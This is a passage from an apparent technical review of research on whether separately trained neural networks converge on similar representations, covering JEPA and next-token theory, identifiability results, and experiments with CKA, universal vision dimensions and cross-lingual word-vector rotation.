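−h · w_y + log Σ exp(h · w_v),

with the sum running over all tokens. The first term pulls the text so far towards the token that follows, and the second prevents collapse. Balestriero and LeCun point out that this has the form of a JEPA whose positive pairs are a text and its own continuation. The two parts come from one document, so they share its author's wording and style, which no image encoder can see. This is why the paper classes next-token prediction as a source of bad views.

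Next-token prediction also makes the representations of contexts with the same continuation more similar. This can connect two descriptions of the same scene, but usually only through long chains of other texts. Common words such as "the" also connect texts about unrelated scenes. Balestriero and LeCun suggest that this is why language models need so much text before they align with image models.

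The argument is partly heuristic. Proposition 3 assumes one encoder and a whitened representation. Next-token prediction instead uses separate vectors for tokens and determines the representation only up to an invertible linear map, much as in Roeder and colleagues' result for classifiers. So Balestriero and LeCun treat the poor alignment of language models as a prediction to test.

Pairs that are bad for alignment may be good for other purposes. In *Good Views Are Not Enough*, Xu (2026) trained small encoders on a world in which a token depended on both the scene and the nuisance. A whitened JEPA represented the scene much more accurately than next-token prediction did. But a linear readout predicting the token from slightly noisy representations had a loss of 0.67 with the JEPA and 0.39 with next-token prediction. The ranking reversed when the token depended only on the scene.

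### Tests with captions and web texts

Balestriero and LeCun tested the predictions by training text encoders of the same size on the same captions but with different targets. The captions came from Flickr30k, where five people describe each photograph. Balestriero and LeCun compared the encoders with DINOv2, a large image model trained without text, and repeated the comparison with larger encoders trained on texts about 940 million web images. The last column of the table uses the Wikipedia pictures and captions on which Huh and colleagues tested their hypothesis.

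| Targets of the text encoder | Neighbour score, Flickr captions | Fraction explained by the scene, Flickr captions | Neighbour score, web texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of the same image | 0.232 | 0.804 | 0.184 |
| Parts or masked copies of one text | 0.132 | 0.655 | 0.088 |
| Next token | 0.122 | 0.608 | 0.111 |

The encoder with good views aligns best in both experiments. Training on captions paired by image does not by itself explain its advantage on Flickr, because a next-token predictor trained on two consecutive captions of the same image scored only 0.132.

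The fraction explained by the scene follows the predicted order, but nuisance in the text encoder can account for only part of the misalignment. With 32 coordinates, Theorem 3 gives a squared distance of at least 12.6 for the good-view encoder. The measured squared distance was 33.5, and it would be 64 for completely unrelated representations. One likely reason for the gap is that DINOv2 also learned from bad views, which were crops of single photographs.

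Videos can provide good views for both images and text, because each clip has many frames and, in the dataset used, 20 captions. The neighbour score between image and text encoders was 0.067 with good views for both, 0.059 with good views only for text, 0.043 with good views only for images, and 0.039 with good views for neither. However, DINOv2 agreed more with an image encoder trained on crops of single frames (0.144) than with one trained on different frames (0.132). Agreement therefore depends on whether the two networks' pairs match, even if both are bad.

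On web texts, the good-view encoder, with 109 million parameters, scored 0.184. Qwen2.5-72B, a language model from Alibaba with over 600 times as many parameters, scored 0.154. An encoder trained on only 21.6 million good-view samples scored 0.109, about the same as a model trained on next-token prediction with 900 million samples (0.111). Balestriero and LeCun conclude that good views need 42 times fewer samples. This figure is probably too high, since they did not score the next-token model earlier in training, and it might have reached 0.11 sooner. Each good-view sample also contains three texts, so the ratio in tokens is 14.

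An image captioner wrote two of the three texts for each web image. The text encoder never saw an image, but its training data contained information the captioner had taken from them. In a smaller experiment on 2.24 million images, the encoder scored 0.107 with the captioner's texts. With only the website's text and a language model's paraphrase, it scored 0.060, barely more than the 0.055 for bad views of the website's text alone.

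Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Platonic Reasoning*, largely remove this problem. They took 10 million sentences from Wikipedia and had a text-only language model write two descriptions of an imaginary photograph for each one. They used a few hundred captioned photographs to choose the model's prompt, but trained no network on them. An encoder with 109 million parameters trained on the descriptions scored 0.188 with the largest version of DINOv2, compared with 0.169 for the best of 30 language models with up to 284 billion parameters. Even the encoder shared fewer than two in ten neighbours with DINOv2.

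### How far the idealisations hold

Balestriero and LeCun acknowledge that none of their experiments exactly meets the assumptions of Theorem 1. The most serious difficulty is uniqueness. In the Flickr experiment, both members of a positive pair describe the same photograph. *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous* (Li, 2026) points out that if every caption determined its state, such pairs would never connect two different states. Every function of the state would then have zero loss, and all eigenvalues would be 1, with no gap between them.

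In the three-animal world, one encoder could separate mammals from jellyfish while the other separates dogs from cats. With 60 states and eight coordinates, the best solutions form a 436-dimensional family, and rotations account for only 28 of those dimensions. Theorem 3 does not require a gap, so this objection does not apply to it, but it gives only a minimum distance and cannot guarantee that two encoders align.

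*Platonic Reasoning* likewise notes that pairs from exactly the same state leave the encoder free to choose among functions of the state. Something else must therefore help explain why good views succeed in practice, and the accidental overlaps in Theorem 4 are one possibility. In the Flickr experiment, the encoder received shortened captions, which may coincide for similar scenes. This would connect related states and could create a gap. When Balestriero and LeCun used whole captions, the share of photographs for which the encoder found the right caption fell from 24.6% to 18.5%. They explain the drop differently, arguing that shortening leaves only what two descriptions have in common.

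Theorem 1 also assumes that every input determines its state, but a caption describes only part of a photograph. *Platonic Reasoning* derives the resulting limit. Suppose one coordinate of an image encoder represents coat colour, and the best prediction from the caption has a correlation of 0.6 with it. This coordinate then adds at least 2(1 − 0.6) = 0.8 to the squared distance, however one trains the text encoder. If the captions never mention colour, it adds 2.

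The experiments also replaced whitening with a penalty that pushes the representations towards a Gaussian distribution. Balestriero and LeCun assume without proof that the best solution under this penalty is unique up to rotation. Xu constructed worlds in which this assumption fails even with good views. The simplest has two scenes with two observations each. An encoder that represents only the scene produces two values, which match a Gaussian less closely than four values can. With Xu's settings, the closer match lowers the loss more than separating two observations of the same scene raises it, so every best solution encodes some nuisance. Exchanging the representations of those two observations gives another best solution that is not a rotation of the original.

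In a second example with 512 coordinates, an encoder that represented only the nuisance had a lower loss (1.27) than any that represented only the scene (2.18). Both examples are artificial, and for the second, Xu's proof guarantees only that nuisance makes up at least 0.015% of the variance. But the penalty matters in real training too. When Balestriero and LeCun doubled the penalty's effective weight in the largest web experiment, the neighbour score was 0.121 instead of 0.184.

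### Recovering shared features from pairs across datasets

Earlier theory asked a more modest question, which is whether training can separate shared features from the rest at all. Von Kügelgen and colleagues divide the variables behind an input into content, which is the same in both members of a positive pair, and style, which may differ. Their main theorem concerns an encoder that brings partners together while spreading its outputs as evenly as possible. It proves that the encoder recovers all of the content and none of the style under these assumptions:

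- The variables are continuous, and every combination of values is possible.
- A smooth, invertible function turns the variables into the input.
- Every style variable has some chance of changing between partners.
- The encoder has exactly as many outputs as there are content variables, and training reaches the optimum.

Unlike the JEPA theorem, this one does not require content and style to be independent. But it recovers the content only up to an invertible function, which may bend and stretch the representation, so two encoders could both recover the content and still have a low CKA score.

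In experiments with computer-generated images of objects, the choice of pairs determined which features the representation kept. When each pair was two large crops of the same image, the representation predicted the background's hue perfectly, but a classifier could identify which of seven objects the image showed only 28% of the time. When the researchers also distorted the colours, the hue almost disappeared from the representation and the object could be identified 97% of the time. Both crops showed the same object with or without the distortion, so the easy shared feature, hue, had apparently kept the network from learning the harder one.

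*Identifiability Results for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (Daunhawer, Bizeul and colleagues, 2023) extended the theorem to two modalities that each have unique features. A positive pair is an image and its caption, and the two encoders are trained together. Features unique to one modality cannot help match an image with its caption, so the best solution leaves them out. In simulations, the representations predicted the content almost perfectly and the unique features not at all.

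The result held only partly for generated images and captions. The encoders mostly discarded unique features of the images, such as the position of the spotlight, but a classifier could still identify, with 48% to 80% accuracy, which of five types of phrasing a caption used. Daunhawer and colleagues attribute this to phrasing being a discrete variable, which the theorem excludes. Since the training rewards agreement between the two encoders, their work does not explain why networks trained separately would agree, but it does show that networks can learn a shared representation despite unique features if someone can supply pairs across the datasets.

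### Recovering them without pairs

Sometimes even these pairs are unnecessary. *Unpaired Multi-Domain Causal Representation Learning* (2023) considers several datasets that depend on some of the same hidden variables but have no examples in common. It applies linear independent component analysis, which recovers independent sources from linear mixtures, to each dataset. It then treats sources with the same distribution in different datasets as shared. For example, if the distribution of body length had a long tail and that of coat brightness had two peaks, one could recognise each variable in a second dataset without matching individual animals between the two.

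This requires linear mixtures and sources whose distributions differ enough to tell them apart. *Multi-Domain Causal Representation Learning via Weak Distributional Invariances* (Ahuja, Mansouri and Wang, 2023) relies on a weaker regularity. It proves that autoencoders can separate variables that keep some property, such as their range or variance, across datasets from variables that don't.

The shape of the data can also help match two networks after separate training. Balestriero and LeCun prove that means and covariances do not determine the rotation between two sets of whitened representations, but that k pairs in general position do. They also used an existing method that compares the finer geometry of the two sets and needs no pairs. With their largest good-view text encoder and DINOv2, it ranked the right caption first for 16.4% of 1,000 Flickr photographs on average, compared with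 0.1% by chance. The result varied widely between runs, and the method failed almost completely with the bad-view and next-token encoders trained on the same web texts.

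## Experiments that control how much two datasets share

The theory predicts that two networks learning the same labels will be less aligned when those labels depend on features found in only one of the datasets. It also predicts that changing only the form of the inputs will reduce alignment much less. Existing datasets are poorly suited to testing this because nobody knows exactly which features they share, so several groups have built or altered the training data themselves.

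### Labels built from shared and unique bits

Tjandrasuwita and colleagues generated their data from random strings of zeros and ones. Each example has a shared part x_r and two unique parts, x_u1 and x_u2, and all the bits are independent. Network A receives [x_r, x_u1], and network B receives φ([x_r, x_u2]), where φ is a small non-linear network that changes the form of the input but is assumed to preserve its information. The depth of φ sets the amount of heterogeneity.

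Both networks learn to predict the same label, a non-linear function of eight bits. U of these bits come from the unique parts, split as evenly as possible between A and B, and the other 8 − U come from the shared part. When U is 0, each network receives all eight bits. When U is 8, A receives four of them and B receives the other four.

This tests the label condition directly because raising U doesn't change the number of relevant bits. It only replaces some that both networks receive with others that one network lacks.

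For example, suppose a label depends on only two bits and is 1 if at least one of them is 1. If both bits are shared, the networks can make identical predictions. If one bit is shared and only A receives the other, A can still predict the label perfectly, but B is certain of it only when the shared bit is 1. If each network receives a different bit, their best predictions are independent. Hidden layers that encoded only these predictions would have CKA scores of 1, 0.33 and 0 in the three cases.

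The same calculation is easy for eight bits if the label is simply their sum.

| U | Relevant bits in both inputs | Only in A's input | Only in B's input | CKA between the best predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0.44 |
| 6 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0.16 |
| 8 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Tjandrasuwita and colleagues trained networks A and B separately, with five random seeds. A always had one layer, while B had between one and ten. As U rose, the highest alignment between A and any version of B fell, whatever the depth of φ.

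This result supports the label condition outside the linear model for which Ziyin and Chuang stated it, though Ziyin is also an author of this experiment. It gives less evidence about why the networks align. When U is 0, the label contains no noise, so SGD's gradient penalty could not have favored one perfect solution over another. The experiment also used AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, rather than SGD. Something other than the mechanism in the alignment theorem probably caused the alignment.

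It is also unclear whether the experiment supports the converse claim, that unique features do no harm if the labels don't depend on them. The main text describes a design in which only the choice of relevant bits changes. Each network has 12 inputs and only eight bits matter, so the inputs could then include irrelevant unique bits even when U is 0. But under the formulas in the appendix, each input has exactly U unique bits. The two inputs would then have no unique features when U is 0, so the good alignment there would not be evidence that irrelevant unique features are harmless.

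The choice of score may also hide part of the effect. Tjandrasuwita and colleagues compared every layer of A with every layer of B and reported the best match. If 8 of the 12 inputs were shared and φ changed nothing, two layers that only copied their inputs would have a CKA score of 0.67, whatever the labels depended on.

### What extra depth can repair

B's encoder has to undo the transformation φ before its representation can match A's. When U was low, alignment was highest when the encoder had many more layers than φ. As U rose, extra depth stopped reliably improving alignment. More layers can help a network invert a complicated transformation, but they can't recover bits missing from its input.

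However, increasing heterogeneity by making φ deeper lowered the maximum alignment that the networks reached. In the linear model, one matrix can undo any change of form that the theorem allows, but a deep non-linear φ may be too hard for a ten-layer encoder to invert even if φ preserves all the information.

### Better predictions without better alignment

Huh and colleagues found that better language models are more aligned with vision models. Tjandrasuwita and colleagues likewise found that B was more aligned with A when it performed better, provided all the relevant bits were shared. As U rose, the median correlation between performance and alignment fell towards zero, and some correlations were negative when U was greater than 3. Deeper versions of B still performed better at every level of U, so when U was high, B improved without becoming more like A.

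This can happen, for example, when the label is the sum of eight bits. Suppose U is 4 and A already makes the best predictions it can. If B uses only the four shared bits, it explains half of the label's variance, and its CKA score with A is 0.67. If B then learns to use its two unique bits as well, it explains three quarters of the variance, but the score falls to 0.44.

The order of learning matters. If B had learned its unique bits first, it would have explained a quarter of the variance, with a CKA score of 0. Learning the shared bits afterwards would have raised the explained variance to three quarters and the CKA score to 0.44. Differences in learning order could explain why the correlations varied so much between runs when U was high.

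### Damaged captions and photographs

Tjandrasuwita and colleagues then used the same Wikipedia pictures and captions, and the same vision and language models, as Huh and colleagues. To vary "uniqueness", they deleted a percentage of the characters in each caption and replaced a percentage of the pixels in each picture with random noise. The highest neighbour score between the language models and DINOv2 fell as these percentages increased. It also fell for vision models trained in four other ways.

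With 5% damage, the better language models were clearly more aligned with DINOv2. At 25%, models with lower alignment outperformed models with higher alignment, and by 45% alignment and performance had little correlation. The best performers at these levels were smaller models from the BLOOM family.

This is a different kind of test from the experiment with bits, although it looks like a large-scale version of it. The researchers downloaded models that other people had already trained and damaged only the inputs used to compare them. No model learned from the damaged data, so the result can't show how differences in training data affect representations. Even two models that had learned exactly the same features might score lower on damaged pairs, because the inputs in each pair have less in common and look less like the models' training data.

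The damage is also a poor substitute for a unique feature, because deleting letters only removes information from a caption, and random pixels add variation that is useless for any task. Testing the label condition properly would require training new models, for example on captions with every colour word removed, and then comparing them on intact pairs.

### Digits, sarcasm and humour

In a third experiment, Tjandrasuwita and colleagues trained new networks on real data, using five datasets from MultiBench, a collection in which each example combines several kinds of data, such as the picture, sound and words of a video clip. For each kind of data, they trained transformers with one to ten layers and three random seeds. They then tested whether the networks for one kind of data performed better the more closely they aligned with the best network for another kind.

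| Dataset | What the networks predict | Correlation between alignment and performance |
|---|---|---|
| AVMNIST | Which digit someone wrote and said | 0.944 and 0.974 |
| MUStARD | Sarcasm in television shows | 0.01 to 0.53 |
| MOSI | Sentiment in opinion videos | −0.37 to 0.29 |
| UR-FUNNY | Humour in talks | −0.38 to 0.35 |
| MOSEI | Sentiment in online videos | −0.37 to −0.15 |

AVMNIST is an unusually clean example of labels that depend only on a shared feature. It pairs each picture of a handwritten digit with a recording of a person reading the same digit aloud. The handwriting and voices vary, so each pair shares only the digit, which is also the label. As the networks get better at recognising digits, their representations should therefore become more alike.

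A high correlation shows only that alignment rose with accuracy, not that alignment was high. Some of this rise may be almost automatic, because two networks that both sort their inputs into ten tight, evenly spaced clusters will align regardless of what else they have learned.

On the other four datasets, 13 of the 24 correlations were negative. Each correlation was computed from only 30 networks, so chance alone would often produce values between about -0.36 and 0.36, and 16 of the 24 fall in that range. The safer conclusion is that alignment did not reliably predict performance, rather than that it hurt performance.

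Tjandrasuwita and colleagues attribute the contrast to unique information, since the words, voice and face in a video may each provide evidence about sarcasm or humour that the others lack. This is plausible, but the datasets also differ in size and difficulty, as AVMNIST has 55,000 training pairs and an easy task, while MUStARD has 414 training clips and a hard one. Nobody controlled the amount of shared information in these datasets, so they provide weaker evidence than the random bits.

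### Separate samples and separate tasks

Two networks can also differ because they were trained on different examples of the same kind of thing. *Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* (2025), by Vu, Li and colleagues, compares the effect of training on separate samples with the effect of training on separate tasks.

In one experiment, pairs of networks learned to classify CIFAR-100 photographs, and the researchers varied how many of the photographs both networks saw. A line fitted to the results rises from a CKA score of about 0.45 with no photographs in common to 0.57 with all of them in common. Perfect alignment would score 1, so the networks were far from it even with the same training data, and sharing all the photographs closed only about a fifth of the gap between 0.45 and 1.

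That fifth might be even smaller with more data. CIFAR-100 has only 500 training photographs per class, and Umar and Laio's formula for linear networks implies that differences between independent samples matter less as the samples get larger.

In another experiment, the researchers trained the two networks on identical images from ColorShapeDigit800K, a dataset built around colours, shapes and digits, and varied the overlap between their tasks. The fitted CKA score rose from about 0.01 with no overlap to about 0.65 with complete overlap, an increase of about 0.64, compared with 0.12 for the photographs.

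The two numbers come from different datasets, so their ratio means little. But 0.01 is a remarkably low score for networks that learned from the same images. The linear model gives a similar result in the extreme case where one network has to predict only body length and another only coat brightness. Their favoured representations then have a CKA score of exactly 0, although both networks receive both features.

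Hermann and Lampinen found that a decoder can still identify colour in a network trained to name shapes. Their finding is compatible with the result above if the irrelevant features remain but account for little of the variance, because CKA gives such features almost no weight.

A high score is harder to interpret here than a low one, because similar architectures can produce high scores without any learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared 14 language models and found an average CKA of 0.61 between the trained models but 0.86 between untrained ones with random weights. Architectural similarity can't explain why the scores in the ColorShapeDigit800K experiment changed so much with the tasks, but it makes any single score hard to interpret without an untrained baseline.

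In one experiment, however, Vu and colleagues gave the two networks different classes of CIFAR-100 instead of different photographs, and the networks became less similar as they had more classes in common. One possible reason is that networks can learn the same features from different classes. For example, telling wolves from foxes and telling lions from tigers both require attention to fur, faces and body shape.

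Another possible reason is that the number of classes changed along with the overlap. In the linear model, giving each network more randomly chosen labels makes the two representations more similar even if they have no label in common. An experiment that changes both the number of classes and their overlap can't separate the two effects.

The study is also limited because it relies mainly on CKA, uses small models (ResNet-18 classifiers, a variational autoencoder and the language model nanoGPT), and only compares networks with the same architecture. Vu and colleagues presented a revised version, *Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. According to its abstract, the experiments now extend to large language models, and both kinds of overlap are "positively associated" with similarity in many of the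 settings, which allows for exceptions such as the CIFAR-100 classes.

### Separate tasks that depend on the same features

Networks with no task in common can still learn very similar representations. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* describes small transformers that answered geometric questions about 5,075 real cities. The networks received randomly assigned city numbers and answers such as the distance between two cities, the angle formed by three, or the compass direction from one to another, but they never saw a map.

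Networks trained on one such task answered its questions accurately, with one exception, and most encoded the cities' coordinates in a form a linear decoder could read. But they arranged the cities differently. The distance task produced thread-like shapes, while the compass task produced separate clusters. The CKA score for some pairs of tasks was as low as 0.48. When each network learned two tasks, every pair of task combinations scored above 0.84, even those with no task in common. Adding a third task made little further difference in the later layers.

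This result is very different from the one with colours, shapes and digits, probably because the tasks depend on different things. A city's two coordinates determine the answers to all the geometric questions, whereas a network that has to name a colour can ignore the digit. If so, two networks need tasks that require the same features in order to learn shared representations, but the tasks themselves can differ.

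The architecture alone does not explain the high scores. Networks trained only to judge whether two line segments cross failed to learn the task, and their CKA scores with the other networks were close to zero. Networks trained on any second task as well did learn it. The amount of data is harder to rule out as an explanation. Each task came with a million examples, so a network trained on two tasks saw twice as many different examples, although it trained for the same number of steps.

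The same study also tested the effect of adding new data after a representation has formed. A network that had learned all seven tasks was trained further on two of them, using questions about 100 invented cities in the Atlantic. When one of the two tasks was distance, a decoder fitted to the real cities misplaced the invented ones by nearly ten times as much as when neither was. A network trained on the invented cities from the beginning placed them as accurately as the real ones. Whether two networks share a representation of something new may therefore depend on when they learned about it and through which task.

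### Language models trained on altered text

Researchers can remove one kind of information at a time from natural text, although they can't assemble such text from independent features. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did this to study how language models represent numbers. They trained transformers with 300 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of web text and altered only the text. They then examined the vectors each network assigns to the numbers 0 to 999 before its first layer.

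They tested whether the vectors for successive numbers tend to repeat every 2, 5 and 10 steps, and whether a linear classifier can identify a number's last digit from its vector. The table gives the classifier's score, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

| Training text | Score for the last digit |
|---|---|
| Original | 85.4 |
| At most eight numbers in each sequence | 77.2 |
| Text cut into windows of 64 tokens | 72.0 |
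| Only one number in each sequence | 45.0 |
| Text cut into windows of two tokens | 40.6 |
| Numbers exchanged between texts | 28.8 |
| Every number replaced at random, with frequencies preserved | Chance |

The periodic pattern appeared in all of these networks. It requires only that some numbers appear more often than others in a regular way, as they do in ordinary writing. Encoding the last digit requires more information, which comes partly from the words around a number and partly from other numbers nearby, and the score fell when either source was missing.

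Fu and colleagues prove that the pattern is necessary but not sufficient for a linear classifier to read the last digit. A strong pattern means that the average vectors for numbers ending in 0, in 1, and so on lie far apart, but individual numbers can still scatter widely around these averages. If they scatter enough, the ten groups overlap and no linear classifier can separate them.

Two networks trained on different texts can therefore share a noticeable pattern even though only one encodes the last digit in a usable way. Someone who looked only at the pattern would conclude that number representations are universal, but testing for the last digit would reveal the difference.

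The architecture and optimiser also caused differences. An LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, trained on the original text had an even stronger periodic pattern than the transformer, but the classifier stayed near chance. Changing the transformer's optimiser from Muon to AdamW lowered its score from 85.4 to 72.1, about as large an effect as cutting the text into windows of 64 tokens.

### Addition in different number systems

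Fu and colleagues also trained transformers from scratch to add. In sums of numbers with up to nine digits, the networks read and wrote each number in three-digit blocks. To produce each block of the answer, a network has to add two blocks and any carry, then keep only the last three digits. Networks trained with either optimiser developed the same periodic pattern, and the classifier identified the last digit almost perfectly.

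With sums below 1,000, every number fitted in a single block, so the networks no longer had to break the answer into parts. The targets allowed other ways of representing the numbers, and even networks trained on the same sums formed different representations depending on the optimiser and the random seed.

The number system also affected what the networks learned. Networks that learned to add in base 10 encoded the remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10, while those that learned in base 15 encoded them for 3, 5 and 15. In base 16, the pattern had arbitrary periods and the classifiers did no better than chance. Numbers can be converted between bases without loss, so these datasets carried the same information in different forms.

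But changing the base alters the targets as well as the inputs, because the network has to write its answer in the new digits. Ziyin and Chuang's theory predicts that transforming the targets can spoil alignment even when transforming the inputs does not. The addition experiment is consistent with that prediction but does not test it directly, because Fu and colleagues changed inputs and targets together and did not measure the alignment between the networks.

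## How alike are networks trained on different real datasets

Researchers can design two datasets to share chosen features, but most networks learn from data collected for other purposes. The first comparisons across such datasets used image classifiers. Lenc and Vedaldi stitched networks trained on ImageNet, which mostly shows objects and animals, to networks trained on Places, which shows scenes. The early layers were nearly interchangeable, but the deeper ones were less so. Kornblith and colleagues used CKA to compare networks trained on CIFAR-10 with networks trained on CIFAR-100, and also found that early layers were more alike than deeper ones. The representations these networks shared differed from those of untrained networks.

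### Comparing weights instead of activations

Both of those studies compared activations. *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs* (Guth and Ménard, 2024) examined whether the similarity extends to the weights. It studied convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which slide small filters across an image. Each layer has many channels, and one might respond to vertical edges and another to green patches. A neuron in the next layer combines all the channels over a small window of neighbouring positions, so its weights have a spatial part and a channel part.

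Guth and Ménard trained networks with the standard VGG design on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and computed the main patterns along which their spatial filters vary. From the second layer onwards, every layer had much the same small set of smooth patterns, whichever dataset the network was trained on. The patterns were also recognisably the same for filters three, five and seven pixels wide. A network kept most of its performance when its spatial filters were frozen to these patterns and it could learn only how to mix channels.

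Channel weights are harder to compare because the axes differ from network to network. In network A from the first section, one neuron separates mammals from jellyfish and the other separates dogs from cats. A neuron in A's next layer with weights (1, 0) responds to mammals, but in the copy turned by 90°, the neuron that does the same job has weights (0, 1). Their weights look unrelated until they are rotated in the same way as the activations. For each layer, Guth and Ménard found the rotation that best matches one network's activations to the other's, and applied it to the weights of the next layer. They then compared the covariances of the weights, which describe the directions that a layer's neurons use most. This comparison doesn't require each neuron to have a counterpart in the other network.

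For two covariance matrices C₁ and C₂, their raw score is

‖C₁^(1/2) C₂^(1/2)‖₁ / √(tr C₁ · tr C₂),

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the singular values and tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. The score is 1 for identical covariances, but it can be high for rather different ones. If one layer's weights have variances 4 and 1 along two axes and the other's have 1 and 4, the score is still 4/5. Guth and Ménard therefore rescaled it. On the new scale, 0 is the similarity that remains after a random rotation of one set of weights, and 1 is the similarity one would expect between two samples of neurons from the same distribution.

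The baseline compared two networks trained on ImageNet from different random starting weights. The other comparisons were between networks trained on CIFAR-10, on five of its classes, on CIFAR-100, and on two non-overlapping sets of 100 ImageNet classes. All images were 32 pixels wide, and all networks had the same design. For every pair of datasets, the channel weights were clearly similar well beyond the first few layers, and the similarity decreased gradually towards the output.

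This is better evidence of a common computation than similar activations would be, though the datasets are fairly similar. All of them consist of small photographs of everyday things, labeled by name. The experiment is also unusually useful for testing theory because Guth and Ménard trained with SGD and no weight decay, which is closer to the setting of the alignment theorem than the Adam-based experiments are.

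### What random labels change

Guth and Ménard also kept the ImageNet photographs and replaced the labels with random ones. A network can fit such labels only by memorising each photograph's label. It still has to tell photographs apart, but grouping photographs of dogs together does not help.

The spatial patterns survived this change with slight distortion, but the channel weights did not. Two networks trained on the same photographs, one with true labels and one with random labels, had a similarity of only about 0.2 on the rescaled measure. Yet two networks trained on different sets of random labels were highly similar up to the fifth layer.

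Training on random labels made the channel weights differ more than switching photograph collections did. But two unrelated sets of random labels led to much the same weights, so the specific labels mattered little. The weights seem to depend mainly on what the labels require the network to do. Both random tasks require it to distinguish individual photographs, whereas the true labels require it to ignore most of the differences between them. This fits the theories of labels, in which networks trained on different tasks can share a representation if the tasks depend on the same features.

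The networks with random labels trained for four times as long as the others, which may explain part of the difference between the two groups. Guth and Ménard suggest that networks may fall into classes that depend only on the amount of noise in the labels, but they tested only networks trained with no labels randomised or all of them randomised.

### Universal dimensions in 162 vision models

In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) compared 162 networks that differed in architecture, training data and objective. They showed each network the same 22,248 photographs, twelve for each of 1,854 kinds of object, and recorded the activity in the layer just before the output.

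For each model, the researchers computed the similarity of every pair of photographs on a scale from 0 to 1 and put the results in a matrix S. They then looked for a matrix W with 50 columns and no negative entries that makes WWᵀ as close as possible to S. Each column is a dimension, and every photograph has a loading on it. One dimension might have high loadings for food and loadings near zero for everything else. Because the photographs were the same for every model, dimensions from different models can be compared directly.

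The universality score measures how reliably a dimension recurs:

1. For two models, compute the squared cosine between the loadings of each dimension in one and each dimension in the other.
2. Pair the dimensions one to one so that the total agreement is as high as possible.
3. Correct each agreement for chance. Shuffling the photographs gives a threshold a, and an agreement s becomes (s − a)/(1 − a), or zero if s is below a. With a threshold of 0.2, for example, an agreement of 0.6 becomes 0.5.
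4. Average the corrected agreement over the other 161 models.

The scores of the 8,100 dimensions ranged from almost 0 to 0.54, with an average of 0.196. Even the same model does not score 1 against itself, because repeated factorisations of S give slightly different results. The median agreement between repetitions was 0.84. Mahner and colleagues did not retrain models on the same data from new starting weights, so it is unclear how much of the gap between 0.196 and 0.84 would remain if the models had the same data and design.

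Training clearly changes the representations, since untrained networks scored only 0.047 against the trained models, not far above the 0.030 for random noise. But untrained networks scored 0.223 against one another, slightly more than the 0.196 among trained models. So different designs with random weights also impose a common structure on the photographs, and training replaces it with another. The trained models' score alone is therefore not evidence that training makes networks more alike.

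### The role of the training data

Mahner and colleagues conclude that neither architecture nor objective nor training data accounts for universality. Two comparisons support the claim about data. Six models trained on ImageNet-1K, which has a thousand classes, were about as universal as six similar models trained on the much larger ImageNet-21K. Seven versions of CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions, shared a design but were trained on different web collections. Their universality scores varied less than those of seven models picked at random.

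However, both tests compare how universal the models are on average, not whether they have the same dimensions. Two models can each share a fifth of their structure with other models without sharing the same fifth. The training data could therefore substantially affect what each model represents even when their scores are equal.

Another comparison used data that differed more. Its four small networks had the same design and self-supervised objective but learned from different kinds of photographs.

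| Training photographs | Average universality |
|---|---|
| Faces only | 0.056 |
| Scenes | 0.086 |
| Varied photographs (OpenImages) | 0.102 |
| ImageNet | 0.106 |

The network trained on faces was barely more universal than untrained networks, although its dataset was more than twice the size of ImageNet. One would expect this if a dataset leaves out most of the features that the other models share. A network trained only to tell faces apart does not need to distinguish a hammer from a banana. Mahner and colleagues warn that size and composition vary together in these datasets, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of diversity.

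The training task made a larger difference than the kind of photograph. Mahner and colleagues also analysed 25 networks with the same design, each trained on the same images for a different visual task. Networks trained to classify objects or scenes were the most universal group. The score was 0.125 higher for classifying objects, the most universal task, than for removing noise from an image, the least universal. Scores for the four kinds of photographs in the table differed by at most 0.050.

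### Matching word vectors by rotation

Comparing word embeddings across languages is an older and in some ways stricter test. A word embedding assigns each word a vector, trained so that words used in similar contexts have vectors that lie close together. The coordinates are arbitrary, so vectors trained on English and Spanish text need not match number by number. Their arrangement may still be similar, because in both languages the word for "dog" is used more like the word for "cat" than like the word for "parliament". If it is, a rotation can roughly align one set of vectors with the other.

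Suppose the English vectors are (1, 2) for "dog", (2, 1) for "cat" and (3, −1) for "fish", and the Spanish vectors are (−2, 1) for "perro" and (−1, 2) for "gato". A quarter turn takes (1, 2) to (−2, 1) and (2, 1) to (−1, 2). The same turn takes "fish" to (1, 3), which is where one should look for the Spanish word "pez". With real vectors the match is never exact, and one seeks the rotation R that makes the sum of

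‖Rxᵢ − yᵢ‖²

as small as possible over known pairs of words xᵢ and yᵢ. This is called the Procrustes problem, and it has a simple solution: add up the matrices yᵢxᵢᵀ, take the singular value decomposition of the sum and leave out the stretch, so that only the two rotations remain. Guth and Ménard used the same method to align their hidden layers.

Researchers can even look for the rotation without a dictionary. A second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish rotated English vectors from Spanish ones, and training adjusts the rotation until the discriminator can no longer distinguish them. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) describes how this idea was extended to speech, using a linear map to connect separately trained vectors for spoken and written words. This map performed well, though not as well as one learned from known pairs.

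How well the method works depends heavily on the data. In *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*, Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić (2018) tested it on text from different domains, including parliamentary debates and documents about medicines. It worked well for English and Spanish when both sets of vectors came from the same domain, but failed when the domains differed. This is what the theory of unique features would suggest, since word embeddings are trained to predict the surrounding text, and a word like "tablet" appears near different words in a parliamentary debate than in a medicine leaflet.

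Part of the failure, though, came from the search for the rotation. Matching became more robust when Søgaard and colleagues used words spelled the same in both languages as a weak dictionary. A usable rotation may therefore exist even where a method without word pairs fails to find it.

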